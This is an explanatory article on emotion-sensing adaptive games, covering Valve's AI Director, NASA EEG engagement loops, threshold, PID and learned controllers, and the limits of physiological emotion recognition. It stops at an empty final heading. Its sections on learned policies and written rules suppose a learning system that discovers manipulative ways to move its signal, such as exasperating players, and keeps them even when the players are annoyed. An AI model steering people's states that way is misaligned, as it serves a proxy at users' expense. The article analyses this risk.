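# What emotion-sensing adaptive games show about systems that steer user states

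## What is an emotion-sensing adaptive game, and when does it steer a player instead of serving one?

An emotion-sensing adaptive game is a video game that measures a player's body, face or behavior during play, uses those measurements to estimate how the player feels, and changes in response. A horror game of this kind might send fewer monsters once the player's palms start to sweat. Designers have tried the idea since at least 1984, when the racing game *CalmPrix* took skin readings through a modified Apple II mouse. *A Design Exploration of Affective Gaming* (Robinson, 2022) found no widespread commercial hit on any major platform after decades of research. That research did produce experiments in which software measured a player's state, acted to change it and measured it again, and the player could report whether the change was welcome.

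### One pass through the loop

In the cooperative horror game *Left 4 Dead 2*, for example, four players (the Survivors) fight through crowds of zombies (the Infected) to reach a safe room. A program that Valve, the game's studio, calls the AI Director controls how many Infected appear and when.

In the first *Left 4 Dead*, the Director worked without any sensor. Booth's *The AI Systems of Left 4 Dead* describes how it computed a number for each Survivor's "emotional intensity" from events in the game. The number rose when the Infected injured the player, in proportion to the damage, and when an Infected died nearby, with closer deaths raising it more. It decayed toward zero over time, except while Infected were actively fighting the player. The Director used the highest of the four numbers to run a fixed cycle. It sent the full population of threats until intensity crossed a peak threshold,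 kept them coming for another three to five seconds, then cut them to a minimum and waited for the number to fall. The team then got 30 to 45 seconds of rest, or less if it moved far enough ahead, before the build-up began again.

Valve later tried replacing the estimate with a measurement. *Biofeedback in Gameplay* (Ambinder, 2011) presents an experiment in which the Director of *Left 4 Dead 2* used skin conductance, the skin's electrical conductivity, which rises with sweating. When a mob of zombies rushes the team, the player tenses, the sweat glands become more active, and a sensor on the skin picks up the change. A log in the slides shows several readings within one second, interleaved with game events such as the pickup of a first-aid kit. The software treats the readings as the player's level of arousal, and the Director uses that level when it populates the next stretch of the game.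 According to *Game Developers Conference 2011* (Tom's Hardware, 2011), a press report on the talk, the readings affected when mobs arrived and which type of boss zombie the players met. The new attack or lull provokes another bodily response, which the sensor picks up in turn.

Ambinder reported that players enjoyed the game more when it adapted to their measured arousal than when it adapted to estimated arousal. The slides don't give the number of players or the size of the difference, so the result is best taken as a demonstration that a commercial game can adapt to measured arousal.

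Researchers call this cycle the affective loop. Yannakakis and Melhart (2023), in *Affective Game Computing*, divide it into four phases: elicitation (the mob provokes a response), sensing (the sensor records it), detection (the software infers a state) and adaptation (the game changes what comes next). In the last phase, the game should keep the player's experience "within predetermined bounds", a phrase that doesn't specify who sets the bounds. Lopes, Fachada and Fonseca (2025), in *Closing the Loop in Affect-Driven Game Adaptation*, count a loop as complete only when data about the player feed a model of the player's experience and the model's output changes the game, so software that only recognizes emotions doesn't qualify.

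### The states and the signals

Most of this work describes feelings along two dimensions, arousal (how activated or calm a person is) and valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is). Ambinder pictures an emotion as an arrow, with arousal as its length and valence as its direction. Terror and jubilation are both high in arousal but opposite in valence, so a loop that senses only arousal cannot tell a thrilled player from a miserable one.

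Engagement and frustration also come up constantly. Engagement is roughly how absorbed a person is in the task, and researchers have measured it in very different ways, from heart rate to brain activity. Frustration has a tighter definition. *Using Frustration in the Design of Adaptive Videogames* (Gilleade and Dix, 2004) says it arises when something impedes a player's progress toward a goal. The paper separates "at-game" frustration, where the player cannot work the controls well enough (to perform a fighting-game combination, for example), from "in-game" frustration, where the player does not know what to do next. The difference matters to an adaptive game because each kind needs a different remedy. A hint about where to find a key helps a player who is lost, but not one who can't press the buttons fast enough.

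Sensors record physical events, from which the software has to infer the player's feelings. Skin conductance sensors, usually on the palm or fingers, measure sweat gland activity, which researchers use as a sign of arousal. Heart-rate sensors time the heartbeat from its electrical activity at the chest or from light that tracks blood flow in a fingertip. Heart rate also indicates arousal, but with more delay. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Facial analysis software locates landmarks on the face in a camera image and classifies the expression, mainly as a guide to valence. Games can also use telemetry, which is data the game itself records, such as scores, deaths and choices. Telemetry needs no extra equipment, but it is indirect. Yannakakis and Melhart point out that a player who has stopped doing much could be planning the next quest,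 talking on the phone or bored. Bodily signals are also ambiguous enough that a loop can control its signal well and still get the player's feeling wrong.

### Hidden adaptation and biofeedback

Biofeedback shows people a bodily process they cannot normally see so that they can learn to control it. Therapists have used it to treat conditions such as migraine. A biofeedback game makes that control part of the play. *Affective Videogames and Modes of Affective Gaming* (Gilleade, Dix and Allanson, 2005) contrasts this with games that respond to reactions the player is not trying to control. Players may not know that these games are sensing them, because the designer wants their ordinary reactions. We can call this second arrangement "hidden adaptation."

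Whether a game counts as affective or as biofeedback depends as much on the player's control over their own state as on the software. In *Relax-to-Win*, an early racing game, a player's dragon moved faster as their skin conductance showed them relaxing. Competition makes people tense, so beginners slowed down, fell behind, and grew tenser still. Gilleade and colleagues class the game as affective while this is happening, and as biofeedback once the player has learned to relax on purpose, though the program is the same.

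Valve ran into a similar spiral when it modified the team shooter *Alien Swarm*. Players had to kill 100 enemies in 240 seconds, and the timer sped up as their skin conductance rose. The faster timer raised their arousal, which sped up the timer further, until the developers added a gradual decay. Ambinder noted that players paid attention to both the game and their own emotional response, as one would expect when they can see the rule. Designers still build games on this principle. *Can You Keep Calm?* (2025) adapts a game's difficulty to live heart rate and treats the player's heart as a controller.

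The best early example of a hidden loop is a game that Gilleade and colleagues built. Targets rose from the bottom of the screen, and the player had to destroy them before they reached the top. The software measured the player's resting heart rate, divided the range above it into bands, and treated a rising heart rate as a sign of engagement. It reduced the number of targets if the player became overstimulated and added more if the player's heart rate fell. To keep the odds of winning about the same, it made each target more damaging when there were fewer of them and less damaging when there were more. The researchers did not tell the eight people who tried the game how it used their heart rate.

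Those eight presumably knew about the sensor but not the rule, so concealment comes in degrees. Players can also notice a rule's effects without any explanation. *Mapping the Landscape of Affective Extended Reality* (2026), a review of systems that use bodily data in virtual and augmented reality, describes *HeartFortress*, which gradually slows enemies when the player's heart rate is high, without any command from the player. In an evaluation, 90% of participants reported noticing changes in the number of enemies and 70% in their speed. This matters for steering because players can only react to the game until they work out the rule, after which they can use it, resist it or cheat it.

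### The NASA loop

The practice of treating a person's mental state as something to regulate, with a sensor on one side and an automatic adjustment on the other, owes a good deal to aviation. In the late 1980s the NASA scientist Alan Pope worried that automated cockpits left pilots bored and disengaged, and looked to brain activity for a sign that automation had gone too far. Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, reported a system that switched a task between manual and automatic according to an EEG index:

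engagement index = beta power / (alpha power + theta power)

Alpha, beta and theta are frequency bands of the EEG. Beta activity tends to increase with alertness and theta with inattention, so the ratio should rise as a person becomes more involved.

*Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance* (Freeman, 1995), a NASA-funded replication, describes the switching rule. The computer took over a tracking task when the index was rising, leaving the person to watch, and handed the task back when the index was falling, so the person had to engage again. Engineers call this negative feedback because each change in the index triggers a response that pushes it the other way. The researchers also ran the reverse rule, positive feedback, in which the person stayed in manual control when the index was rising and automation increased when it was falling.

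Running both versions was a clever way to choose among candidate indices. If an index captures engagement and the task mode affects engagement, the loop should be stable under negative feedback and unstable under positive feedback. Pope and colleagues compared four candidates, and the ratio above fitted that pattern best. However, they tested only six subjects and did not report whether anyone performed better. Freeman tested 36 people and recomputed the index every two seconds. The same ratio separated the two kinds of feedback, and tracking error was about 8% lower under negative feedback, although technical problems limited the performance data to 18 people.

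The NASA team had extended this work to games before the 1995 paper appeared. Pope and Bogart (1994) described a video game for training attention that became harder whenever the player's EEG indicated waning attention. They expected that trainees would want to win and, by trying to, would learn to concentrate for longer.

### Steering and serving

Each of these systems does some state steering, which means changing a person's state because the system's objective rewards that state. This is not wrong in itself. People buy horror games to be frightened, so a game that always relieved the fear it detected would defeat their purpose.

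People who seek out a scare do not all want the same amount of fear. *Adrenaline junkies and white-knucklers* (2019) invited 280 visitors to a haunted house to focus on either maximizing or minimizing their fear. The maximizers reported stronger fear, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. A controller with a single high fear target would have helped the first group and worked against the second. *Playing With Fear*, another haunted house study, monitored the heart rates of 110 visitors and found that enjoyment peaked at intermediate levels of fear, so a system that simply maximized fear would overshoot even for people who came to be scared.

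Whether steering serves a player therefore depends on what the player wants from playing, as shown by a choice or a report rather than inferred from the signal the system is optimizing. An unpleasant state can serve the player's goal. *StartleMart*, which Yannakakis and Melhart describe, is a training game for patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. It is set in a supermarket and triggers war sounds, stressful social encounters and flashbacks depending on the patient's skin conductance. The stress is part of exposure therapy, in which patients face what frightens them under controlled conditions. Making a player feel better can also work against their goal. Gilleade and Dix imagine a player who keeps losing to the final boss. An adaptive game could detect the frustration and weaken the boss. This would probably relieve the frustration and, for someone who plays for the challenge, remove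 the point of winning.

The signal doesn't determine which response is right. *Nevermind*, a commercial horror game from 2015, becomes scarier as the player's heart rate rises, while *HeartFortress* eases off. The games respond in opposite ways to the same kind of measurement because their designers had different goals.

Lopes and colleagues distinguish affect-informed adaptation from affective adaptation. Affect-informed adaptation uses signs of emotion to pursue some other aim, such as suitable difficulty or progress in rehabilitation. An example is weakening a boss to match a frustrated player's skill. In affective adaptation, the aim is to produce, hold or reduce an emotional state, as when a game paces zombie attacks to make arousal rise and fall. The distinction is less clear for engagement. Lopes and colleagues list it among the other aims, but in the heart-rate game by Gilleade and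 colleagues, "engagement" meant a heart rate within a chosen range. Neither label indicates whether the player benefits. *StartleMart* targets stress and may help the patient, while weakening the boss only adjusts difficulty but disappoints the player.

### Three questions for every study

*Who chose the target?* The designers of *Left 4 Dead* chose its pattern of peaks and valleys. Booth explains that they took it from the shooter *Counter-Strike*, after observing that constant combat tires players and long quiet spells bore them. Their choice was an informed guess about players in general. A target that the player sets is better evidence of what that player wants. One that a therapist sets with a patient's agreement rests on both the therapist's judgment and the patient's consent. A target that a company picks because it raises revenue may have no connection to what the player wants.

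*Did the system learn how to reach the target, or did it follow written rules?* People wrote the Director's thresholds, the NASA switching rule and the heart-rate bands, and they could say beforehand what the software would do at a given reading. Such a rule can be bad, but it can change only what its designer let it change. A learning system tries actions and increasingly repeats those that bring the signal closer to the target, so it could find a method that nobody had in mind. If a designer rewarded it for raising heart rate, for instance, exasperating the player might work as well as building suspense, and the system could learn to do either.

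*Was the player's own goal measured separately from the optimized signal?* The signal is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what we care about. Evidence that the loop moved the proxy shows only control. Gilleade and colleagues asked their eight players about the experience, and the players generally found it enjoyable, but the researchers describe no version without the loop for comparison. Valve's experiment had a comparison, and its questionnaire asked players to rate enjoyment, frustration and challenge on nine-point scales, apart from the skin readings. Those ratings come closer to measuring the player's own goal, though a player can enjoy a session without getting what he or she came for. Freeman had the easiest case because the subjects' job was to keep a tracking error small, and that error could be measured without interpreting their brain waves.

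## What do these games optimize, and by what rule?

Most adaptive games tested on people are designed to set a suitable difficulty, and most follow rules that a person wrote in advance. The most recent count comes from a systematic review that Lopes and colleagues revised in June 2026. They searched five databases for work from 2015 to 2025 and found 672 records. After they removed duplicates, surveys, theoretical papers, studies without human players and systems that never completed the loop, 23 studies remained.

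Twenty of the 23 studies targeted difficulty, usually together with something else, such as engagement (eight studies) or rehabilitation (three). Seven targeted emotion, five of them along with difficulty and two alone. One of those two used *Vanish*, a horror game that estimated arousal and valence from heart rate, skin conductance and facial muscle activity, then changed the level layout, the creatures, the sound and the player's abilities. The other used a virtual reality scene that chose scenery such as butterflies, puppies, wolves and bears based on EEG readings of attention and relaxation.

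The review covers more than emotion-sensing games. Its definition of a loop includes any data about the player, so a game that widens its platforms after repeated falls can qualify without measuring feelings. Telemetry was the most common kind of data. By the review's coding, seven of the 23 systems used physiological signals, and two more read emotion from the face or voice. The others used data such as deaths, completion times, body movements and questionnaire answers.

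Lopes and colleagues counted 21 uses of written rules and similar hand-built adaptation methods, and five of machine learning. Some systems used more than one method. Only one system used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and reward.

### What the search left out

Lopes and colleagues used narrow search terms. A paper had to contain a word for games; "procedural content generation" (the automatic creation of game content) or its abbreviation; "horror", "stress" or "anxiety"; and a term such as "adaptation". A team that builds a breathing game to teach relaxation may well call it biofeedback and never mention procedural content generation. Lopes and colleagues acknowledge that their search may underrepresent biofeedback work and clinical systems described as simulators or interventions.

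The figure of 23 covers only part of the field and is not a count of every loop ever tested on people. An earlier review, *Theories, methodologies, and effects of affect-adaptive games* (Croissant, Schofield and McCall, 2023), used search terms that combined words for games with general words for adaptation and emotion. It found 3,930 papers and kept 26 studies that compared an affect-adaptive game with a control condition. Only five studies seem to appear in both reviews. Dates and criteria explain part of the difference, since Croissant and colleagues searched in April 2022 and required both emotional data and a control. But their set includes two relaxation-training games, which respond to signals such as breathing, and the newer review has neither. They also cite a review of 162 biofeedback games.

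Difficulty is the most common category in both reviews, and 77% of the games in Croissant and colleagues' set changed their difficulty. But the reviews counted different things. Lopes and colleagues recorded what each system was for, while Croissant and colleagues recorded which part of the game changed. Difficulty can be either the purpose or the part that changes. A designer may want a fair challenge for its own sake, or may make a game harder to raise the player's arousal. In the second case, the game uses difficulty to steer the player's state.

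### Thresholds and proportional correction

The simplest rule is an if-then threshold. Muñoz, Gouveia and colleagues, in *The Biocybernetic Loop Engine*, describe one in *Exerpong*, a version of the game *Pong* for older adults. A projector throws the game onto the floor, and players move the paddle by moving their bodies. The aim is to bring the heart rate into a range that trains the heart without overexertion. The rule uses the heart rate reserve, which is the difference between a person's maximum and resting heart rates:

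- If the average heart rate over 30 seconds is below 50% of the reserve, the ball speeds up.
- Otherwise, the ball slows down.

The one person in the case study, aged 62, had a resting heart rate of 71 beats per minute and an estimated maximum of 164. The threshold was halfway between them, at about 117. The game responds only to whether the average heart rate is above or below the threshold, so averages of 80 and 115 both speed up the ball, although 80 is far from the target and 115 is close to it.

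Rules like this often don't estimate an emotion at all. *Adaptation in Affective Video Games* (Bontchev, 2016) compared 14 games and found that half mapped their readings directly to game settings. These games target the signal itself, and calling it excitement or fear is the designer's interpretation.

Researchers still build systems on simple rules. *Emotion-Driven Adaptive Game System* (Saga and Sumi, 2026) describes software that raises, lowers or holds the difficulty based on facial expressions combined with measures such as stage completion time. The software also switches the genre in a fixed cycle of action, first-person shooter and adventure.

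A proportional rule takes the size of the gap into account. It needs a setpoint, a fixed target value that the controller tries to reach and hold, and it makes a larger correction when the reading is further away:

new difficulty = old difficulty + k × (target arousal − measured arousal)

The constant k, called the gain, determines how strongly the game reacts. If the target is 6 and k is 0.1, a reading of 4 raises the difficulty by 0.2, a reading of 5 raises it by 0.1, and a reading of 8 lowers it by 0.2. Each change is added to the current difficulty, so the game keeps getting harder as long as arousal stays below the target. If a player's arousal barely responds, the difficulty climbs to the maximum the designer has set.

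In *A comparative study of game mechanics and control laws*, Parnandi and Gutierrez-Osuna (2014) tested this rule in a car-racing game with 25 students. (Their printed equation has a minus sign before the correction, but they describe difficulty rising when arousal falls below the target, as in the rule above.) They measured arousal by counting brief rises in skin conductance within a 30-second window. The game became harder through faster driving, worse visibility or random jolts to the steering, depending on the player's group. Changing the speed gave the most control over arousal.

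Even with speed, the count took about 35 seconds on average to peak after the game jumped from its easiest setting to its hardest. A delay of that length makes a controller prone to overshooting, because the game goes on getting harder before the effect of the earlier changes has shown up. A high gain makes the swings larger, and a low gain makes the game slow to respond. Engineers commonly deal with this by adding two terms:

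change in difficulty = kP × error + kI × (sum of past errors) + kD × (rate of change of the error)

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which is common in industry, adjusts the game using the current error (the target minus the reading), the sum of past errors, and the error's rate of change. The sum corrects a gap that persists, and the rate of change damps the swings. In the racing game, arousal crossed the target an average of 5.25 times under PID control and 7.5 times under the simpler rule. The average tracking error was also slightly lower under PID control, but that difference was not statistically significant, and only five people played the PID version.

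The more important choice was the setpoint. Before the adaptive sessions, each student played through a fixed sequence of easy and hard stretches, and Parnandi and Gutierrez-Osuna used that student's average arousal as the target. Five of the nine stretches were at the easiest setting, so the target was weighted towards the arousal of easy play. A personal average allows for differences in how strongly people's skin responds, but it doesn't show how aroused the student wanted to be. The researchers measured arousal, tracking error and oscillation, which show how well the controller held its target but not whether the students liked that level of arousal.

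In the racing game, high arousal makes the driving easier, which brings arousal back down. *Chill-Out* (Parnandi, Ahmed and colleagues, 2014) uses the same arithmetic with the sign reversed. This relaxation game becomes harder when the player's breathing is fast or speeding up, so the player has to breathe more slowly to do well. The racing game uses negative feedback and *Chill-Out* uses positive feedback, the two arrangements that the NASA team compared. Positive feedback tends to make performance unstable, as Bontchev notes, but that can be useful in a training game because it gives the player a reason to learn control.

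### Rules built from players' preferences

A designer who doesn't know the right target can ask players which version of a game they prefer, fit a model to the answers and adjust the game to raise the enjoyment the model predicts. Yannakakis and Hallam did this in *Real-time Game Adaptation for Optimizing Player Satisfaction* with *Bug-Smasher*, a game in which children stamp on lights that appear on a floor of 36 pressure-sensitive tiles. The game used no physiological sensor, but it is a clear example of software maximizing predicted enjoyment.

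In an earlier experiment, 72 children each played pairs of 90-second games and said which was more fun. The researchers used the answers to train a small neural network to give the preferred game a higher score. Its inputs were the child's average response time, the variation in foot pressure, the number of steps on the tiles, and how unpredictably the lights moved around the floor. The best network correctly predicted 90% of the preferences held back for testing.

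The adaptive version worked as follows:

1. After 45 seconds of play, the software computed the four inputs.
2. It calculated whether slightly more unpredictability would raise or lower the predicted fun.
3. It moved unpredictability one level in the better direction, or in a random direction if the difference was negligible. A similar rule adjusted the speed of the lights.
4. It repeated the process at 60 and 75 seconds.

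This method is called gradient ascent because each step moves toward a higher predicted value. It has no setpoint, so the game keeps changing as long as the model predicts an improvement and the settings allow one.

Another 24 children then compared the adaptive game with a fixed one. They found the two equally fun 20 times, and preferred the adaptive game 18 times and the fixed game 12 times, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model, however, predicted more fun from the adaptive game in 28 of the 37 pairs where its predictions for the two games clearly differed. Yannakakis and Hallam observed that the predicted fun rose regardless of which game the child preferred.

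The software raised the number it was built to raise, but the children's opinions matched that number only loosely. The model was still somewhat informative. When children preferred the fixed game, 83% of the adaptive games had included at least one misjudged adjustment, compared with 33% when they preferred the adaptive game. The short time available was probably part of the problem. When the researchers tested three networks on 45-second stretches of play instead of whole games, average accuracy was only about 65%.

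Simpler models can do the same thing. Lopes and colleagues describe a zombie shooter by Nagle and colleagues that used linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs, to predict enjoyment and playing time from a ten-item personality questionnaire. The game used the prediction to choose the player's difficulty scheme. A scheme that does well on one of these targets may not do well on the other.

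Fuzzy control is closer to the if-then rule, but its response changes gradually instead of jumping at a threshold. An ordinary threshold might treat an arousal of 5.9 as "medium" and 6.1 as "high", and respond quite differently to each. A fuzzy controller could treat 6 as half medium and half high, apply both rules at half strength and blend the results. Lara-Alvarez and colleagues, also covered in the Lopes review, used fuzzy control in a mathematics game that estimated valence and arousal from students' speech and adjusted the arithmetic and sound effects. In a study of 40 students, the fuzzy version moved them out of unpleasant, low-energy states faster than a version that adjusted difficulty linearly. People still wrote the rules and decided which emotional states were good.

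### Learned policies

With reinforcement learning, the designer doesn't write down what the game should do at each reading. The designer supplies a list of possible actions and a reward, and the software tries actions and keeps track of what they earn. The result is a policy, a learned mapping from situations to actions. To hold arousal at a setpoint, the designer can use a reward that falls with distance from the target:

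reward = −|measured arousal − target arousal|

The vertical bars mean only the size of the gap counts. The reward is zero at the target and becomes more negative as arousal moves away from it in either direction. A designer who wanted to maximize arousal would instead use the measured arousal as the reward.

The only deep reinforcement learning system among the 23 in the Lopes review was a virtual reality exercise game by Huber and colleagues. Players moved through mazes containing physical exercises and rated the difficulty after each maze. The game had no body sensor, so the software learned from these ratings and used them to choose the next maze and its exercises. Its designers first trained it in simulation, then let it continue learning with 19 people.

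Parnandi and Gutierrez-Osuna suggest a more ambitious use, in which a reinforcement learning controller might learn the best setpoint during play as well as the relationship between difficulty and arousal. A person still chooses the setpoint if the software only learns how to reach it. Software that also learns the setpoint needs some other measure to compare setpoints, such as ratings, performance or time played, and that measure becomes the real objective.

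### Maximizing a state and holding it at a setpoint

A made-up example shows how much depends on the objective. Suppose a horror game can present three events to a player. Each event produces some level of arousal, and the player would rate how enjoyable it was if asked. Both scales run from 0 to 10.

| Event | Arousal | Player's rating | Distance from a setpoint of 6 | Distance from a setpoint of 8 |
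|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet room | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Chase | 6 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Repeated jump scares | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

A system that maximizes arousal selects the jump scares, which this player likes least. A system that minimizes the distance from an arousal setpoint of 6 selects the chase, which the player likes best. But if the designer sets the setpoint at 8, the jump scares are 1 away and the chase is 2 away, so the system selects the jump scares again.

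The setpoint of 8 still limits how far the system will raise arousal. Suppose the designer adds a fourth event that raises arousal to 10. The maximizing system switches to it, but the system with a setpoint of 8 stays with the jump scares, because 9 is closer to 8 than 10 is. Steering toward a setpoint helps the player only if the setpoint is right, and 6 was right only because this player's ratings happen to peak there. With the same setpoint, the system would also give the chase to someone who came for the atmosphere and loves the quiet room.

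Games usually don't have player ratings while they are running, so the designer has to get the target from another source, and different sources give different targets. *Exerpong* took its target from exercise guidelines, which recommend 40% to 70% of heart rate reserve for moderate exercise in older adults. That is a good basis for a fitness game because the guideline concerns the benefit players presumably came for, but no comparable guideline exists for how frightened someone should be.

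A game could instead base its target on what players choose. *Human-Computer Interaction with Adaptable & Adaptive Motion-based Games for Health* (2020) cites gameplay logs in which players of serious games (games with a purpose beyond entertainment) tended to choose fairly low difficulty and quick routes to achievements. Players often report that they prefer a challenge, so a target based on their choices would be easier than one based on a questionnaire, and it isn't obvious which better reflects what the player wants.

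Players in a training game may have good reason to accept more difficulty than feels comfortable. *Your Eyes Controlled the Game* (2025) describes a virtual reality game for cognitive training in which a model set the difficulty from eye tracking and physiological data. This version matched one in which players set the difficulty themselves on performance, workload and learning rate. When people had to do two tasks at once, the model pushed them beyond their comfort zone. That would be a failure in a game played to unwind, but the paper treats it as a success because the aim was to train people to their capacity. It reports no resulting frustration or disengagement.

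### What a field of written rules leaves untested

Most of these games follow rules written in advance, which limits what the experiments can show about systems that learn to steer people. *Exerpong* can speed up a ball to raise the player's heart rate, but it cannot discover that an unfair referee call would do the same. If studies of such games report no manipulative tactics, that is little evidence about learning systems, because the software could not have discovered any.

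Written rules can still have unintended effects, as with the runaway timer in Valve's *Alien Swarm* experiment. But the developers could see which rule was responsible and change it. With a learned policy, they would first have to work out what the software was doing.

Rules also contain guesses about cause and effect. A designer who adds monsters to raise fear assumes that they will. In 15 of the 26 studies that Croissant and colleagues reviewed, the researchers did not use players' own reports to test whether the changed material affected the target emotion. A learning system would tend to correct a wrong guess, because an action that fails to move the signal earns no reward. But it would also keep an action that moved the signal and annoyed the player, so learning could make a game worse for the player even as it got better at reaching its target.

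Where machine learning appears in the Lopes review, it mostly predicts something about the player, such as the level of challenge or the preferred quest. Prediction alone does not involve searching for new ways to change the player. The software in *Bug-Smasher* also adjusts the game to raise a learned model's prediction, but it could change only two settings, at three moments in each game.

Typical experiments would also give a learning system little data to learn from. Most of the 23 studies had small to moderate samples, commonly 20 to 40 people, and several of the rehabilitation studies had far fewer. At one change every 30 seconds, a 20-minute session allows only 40 adjustments. The main exception in size is a study in which Sifa and colleagues recommended quests to more than 25,000 players of a commercial role-playing game, with player retention as one objective.

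Some evidence from games with written rules also applies to systems that learn their own. A chase that raises a player's heart rate will do so whether a designer or an algorithm chose it, so experiments with written rules can show which events affect people, how quickly, and whether they enjoy it. These experiments don't show which of those events a system would settle on if it could try them all and its reward depended on the sensor readings.

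## Does the sensor measure the state the game is meant to change?

The sensor usually measures that state only in part. It can show that a player's heart is beating faster or that they are sweating more, but many things besides the target emotion cause the same changes. Software that infers emotions from such signals scores very well on some laboratory recordings but can drop to chance in daily life. Testing a signal in advance helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the finished game will identify players' states correctly. In *Evaluation of an Adaptive Game that Uses EEG Measures*, Ewing, Fairclough and Gilleade (2016) validated two brain signals on *Tetris* players and built an adaptive game around them, but still came to suspect that the game was misidentifying players' states.

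### One signal, many causes

Skin conductance rises with fear, delight and concentration alike, so systems that use it alone mostly measure general arousal, according to *Late Fusion Model for Emotion Recognition from Facial Expressions and Biosignals*.

Peeters, Dirks and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Assessment of Wrist-Worn Electrodermal Activity Measurement*, raised skin conductance in two different ways. Volunteers first did a Stroop task, naming the ink color of a word that spells out a different color. Later they put on a virtual reality headset and walked along a plank 80 stories above a city. On one of the two wrist sensors, all four measures of skin conductance rose during both tasks. People rated the plank as more stressful, but a game that detects only a rise can't distinguish fear of falling from the effort to get a high score. Heat could also cause the rise, since the wrist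 sweats to cool the body.

Movement causes a similar problem for heart rate. Garmin, whose watches calculate a stress score from the heartbeat, notes that public speaking and running upstairs can both raise heart rate for very different reasons, according to The Star's *Smartwatches may be getting your stress levels wrong, study finds* (2025).

Mental effort can also raise heart rate, even when a player is sitting still. In *Signals of Success and Struggle*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded 35 people playing the card game *Slay the Spire* for the first time. Average heart rate rose between the tutorial and the final boss fight in both the 19 players who won and the 16 who lost. It tended to be higher in the winners, though not significantly, and the winners also reported a more pleasant experience. A game that treated a fast heartbeat as distress and became easier in response would,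 if anything, have intervened more often for the winners.

Pupil size, which some systems use as a sign of effort or excitement, also responds to light. Cao and colleagues found that pupil size did not improve their predictions of who would win, and they suspect changes in screen brightness were partly responsible.

### Readings drift during a session

A reading can change while the player's feelings stay the same, for example while a skin sensor's dry electrodes are still making good contact. Partly for this reason, Peeters and colleagues had people sit still for 15 minutes before the first task, but few players would wait that long for a game to start.

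Suppose a game records a player's resting skin conductance as 2 microsiemens and becomes easier whenever the reading passes 3. If warmer hands and better contact with the sensor add 1.2 microsiemens over half an hour, the game will become easier even though the player is as calm as before. This would happen even if the designer had chosen the right target for that player.

Drift is hard to separate from a real change in the player. The boss in *Slay the Spire* always came last, so the rise in heart rate could reflect the harder fight, growing excitement or the time spent playing. Software that removes every slow trend would also remove signs that a player is gradually getting bored, which many adaptive games are supposed to catch.

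People's own ratings can drift too. *Take it Personally* (Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski, 2026) gives the example of someone who rates finding five dollars as completely positive and later rates winning the lottery the same. A system that learned from the first rating would have a poor basis for interpreting the second.

### How well does software recognize emotion outside the laboratory?

*An ensemble deep learning framework for emotion recognition through wearable devices* reports average accuracies above 99% for nine emotions, using a yes-or-no classification for each. But the recordings were made in a controlled setting with repeated tasks, little movement and carefully placed sensors.

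A model can also score high by recognizing the task instead of the emotion. The popular WESAD dataset contains recordings of people reading, watching funny videos, meditating and taking a social stress test. These activities can themselves affect the body in different ways. *From Stress to Affect* (2026) cautions that a model's performance on WESAD may partly reflect patterns specific to the protocol.

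*FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 kinds of model on 19 datasets of skin conductance and pulse. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of real cases a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect score is 1, and guessing between two equally common classes gives about 0.5. The best score for telling pleasant from unpleasant feelings was 0.98 on WESAD, a laboratory dataset, and 0.40 on a dataset about the fear of public speaking. The best model reached 0.94 on one dataset from daily life, so laboratory data weren't always easier to classify. These are the best results from many attempts on each dataset, so a designer who had to choose a model in advance should expect lower scores.

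How researchers label the data also makes a large difference. Some datasets label a recording by what the person was shown, so everyone who watches a frightening clip counts as frightened. When Singh and colleagues trained models on such labels and tested them against people's own reports, the best F1 score was 0.63. This is a serious limitation for games, because the software already has a record of the monster it sent, and a sensor is only worth adding if it shows how the player responded.

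Kunc and colleagues tested whether a smartwatch could detect intense emotion, pleasant or unpleasant, in daily life. They trained a neural network on unlabeled pulse recordings from 22 people and tested it on 24 others, who had answered 3,066 questions about whether they had just felt an intense emotion. For people whose data the software had not seen, the F1 scores were 0.45 to 0.48, about the same as the 0.46 from random guessing. The same network distinguished movement from stillness with a score of 0.88, so the pulse signal contained usable information about the body, even though the software couldn't detect intense emotion from it.

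Training only on a person's own earlier days raised the score to 0.54, compared with 0.49 for guessing. The test was probably harder than average, because an existing emotion detector had triggered many of the questions and its false alarms were among the "no" answers. Even so, a gain of 0.05 over guessing would be of little use to a game.

Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (2025), compared readings from a Garmin watch with what 781 students reported over three months. The two agreed well on sleep and less well on tiredness. For most students, the watch's stress readings had a very weak association, or none, with the stress they reported. One possible reason is that a watch can register excitement as stress, as Gizmodo's *New Study Finds Smartwatches Aren't That Good at Measuring Stress* reports.

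The signal may hold more information than the score a company builds from it. In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025), heart rate was the physiological measure most strongly associated with self-reported stress, while Garmin's stress score predicted it only marginally.

Cameras have a different problem, because people often don't show what they feel. Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, had 20 people talk with a humanoid robot that used a language model. The facial analysis differed considerably from the emotions people reported. People tended to look serious and concentrated even when they felt good. Analyzing what they said was more reliable. That would help in a game with voice chat, but a person playing alone may say nothing, and will probably be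 concentrating, so their face may be misleading too.

People can also feel something without showing it on their faces. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) analyzed people's expressions during a dynamic automated drive in which a pedestrian crossed the road. The software classified 15 of 24 faces as neutral throughout. The researchers checked the videos and found that the software had not missed any visible reactions, so better software would not have helped.

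The errors probably affect some players more than others. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) notes that facial recognition algorithms perform worse on dark-skinned faces, and Kunc and colleagues warn that optical pulse sensors can also be less accurate on darker skin. A game that relied on either could adapt well for some players and badly for others without the designer noticing.

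None of these studies tested adaptive games, which have some advantages over a watch worn in daily life. As in the *Tetris* experiments, players mostly sit still, the situation changes little from one minute to the next, and a short calibration can adjust the software to each person.

### The EEG *Tetris* experiments

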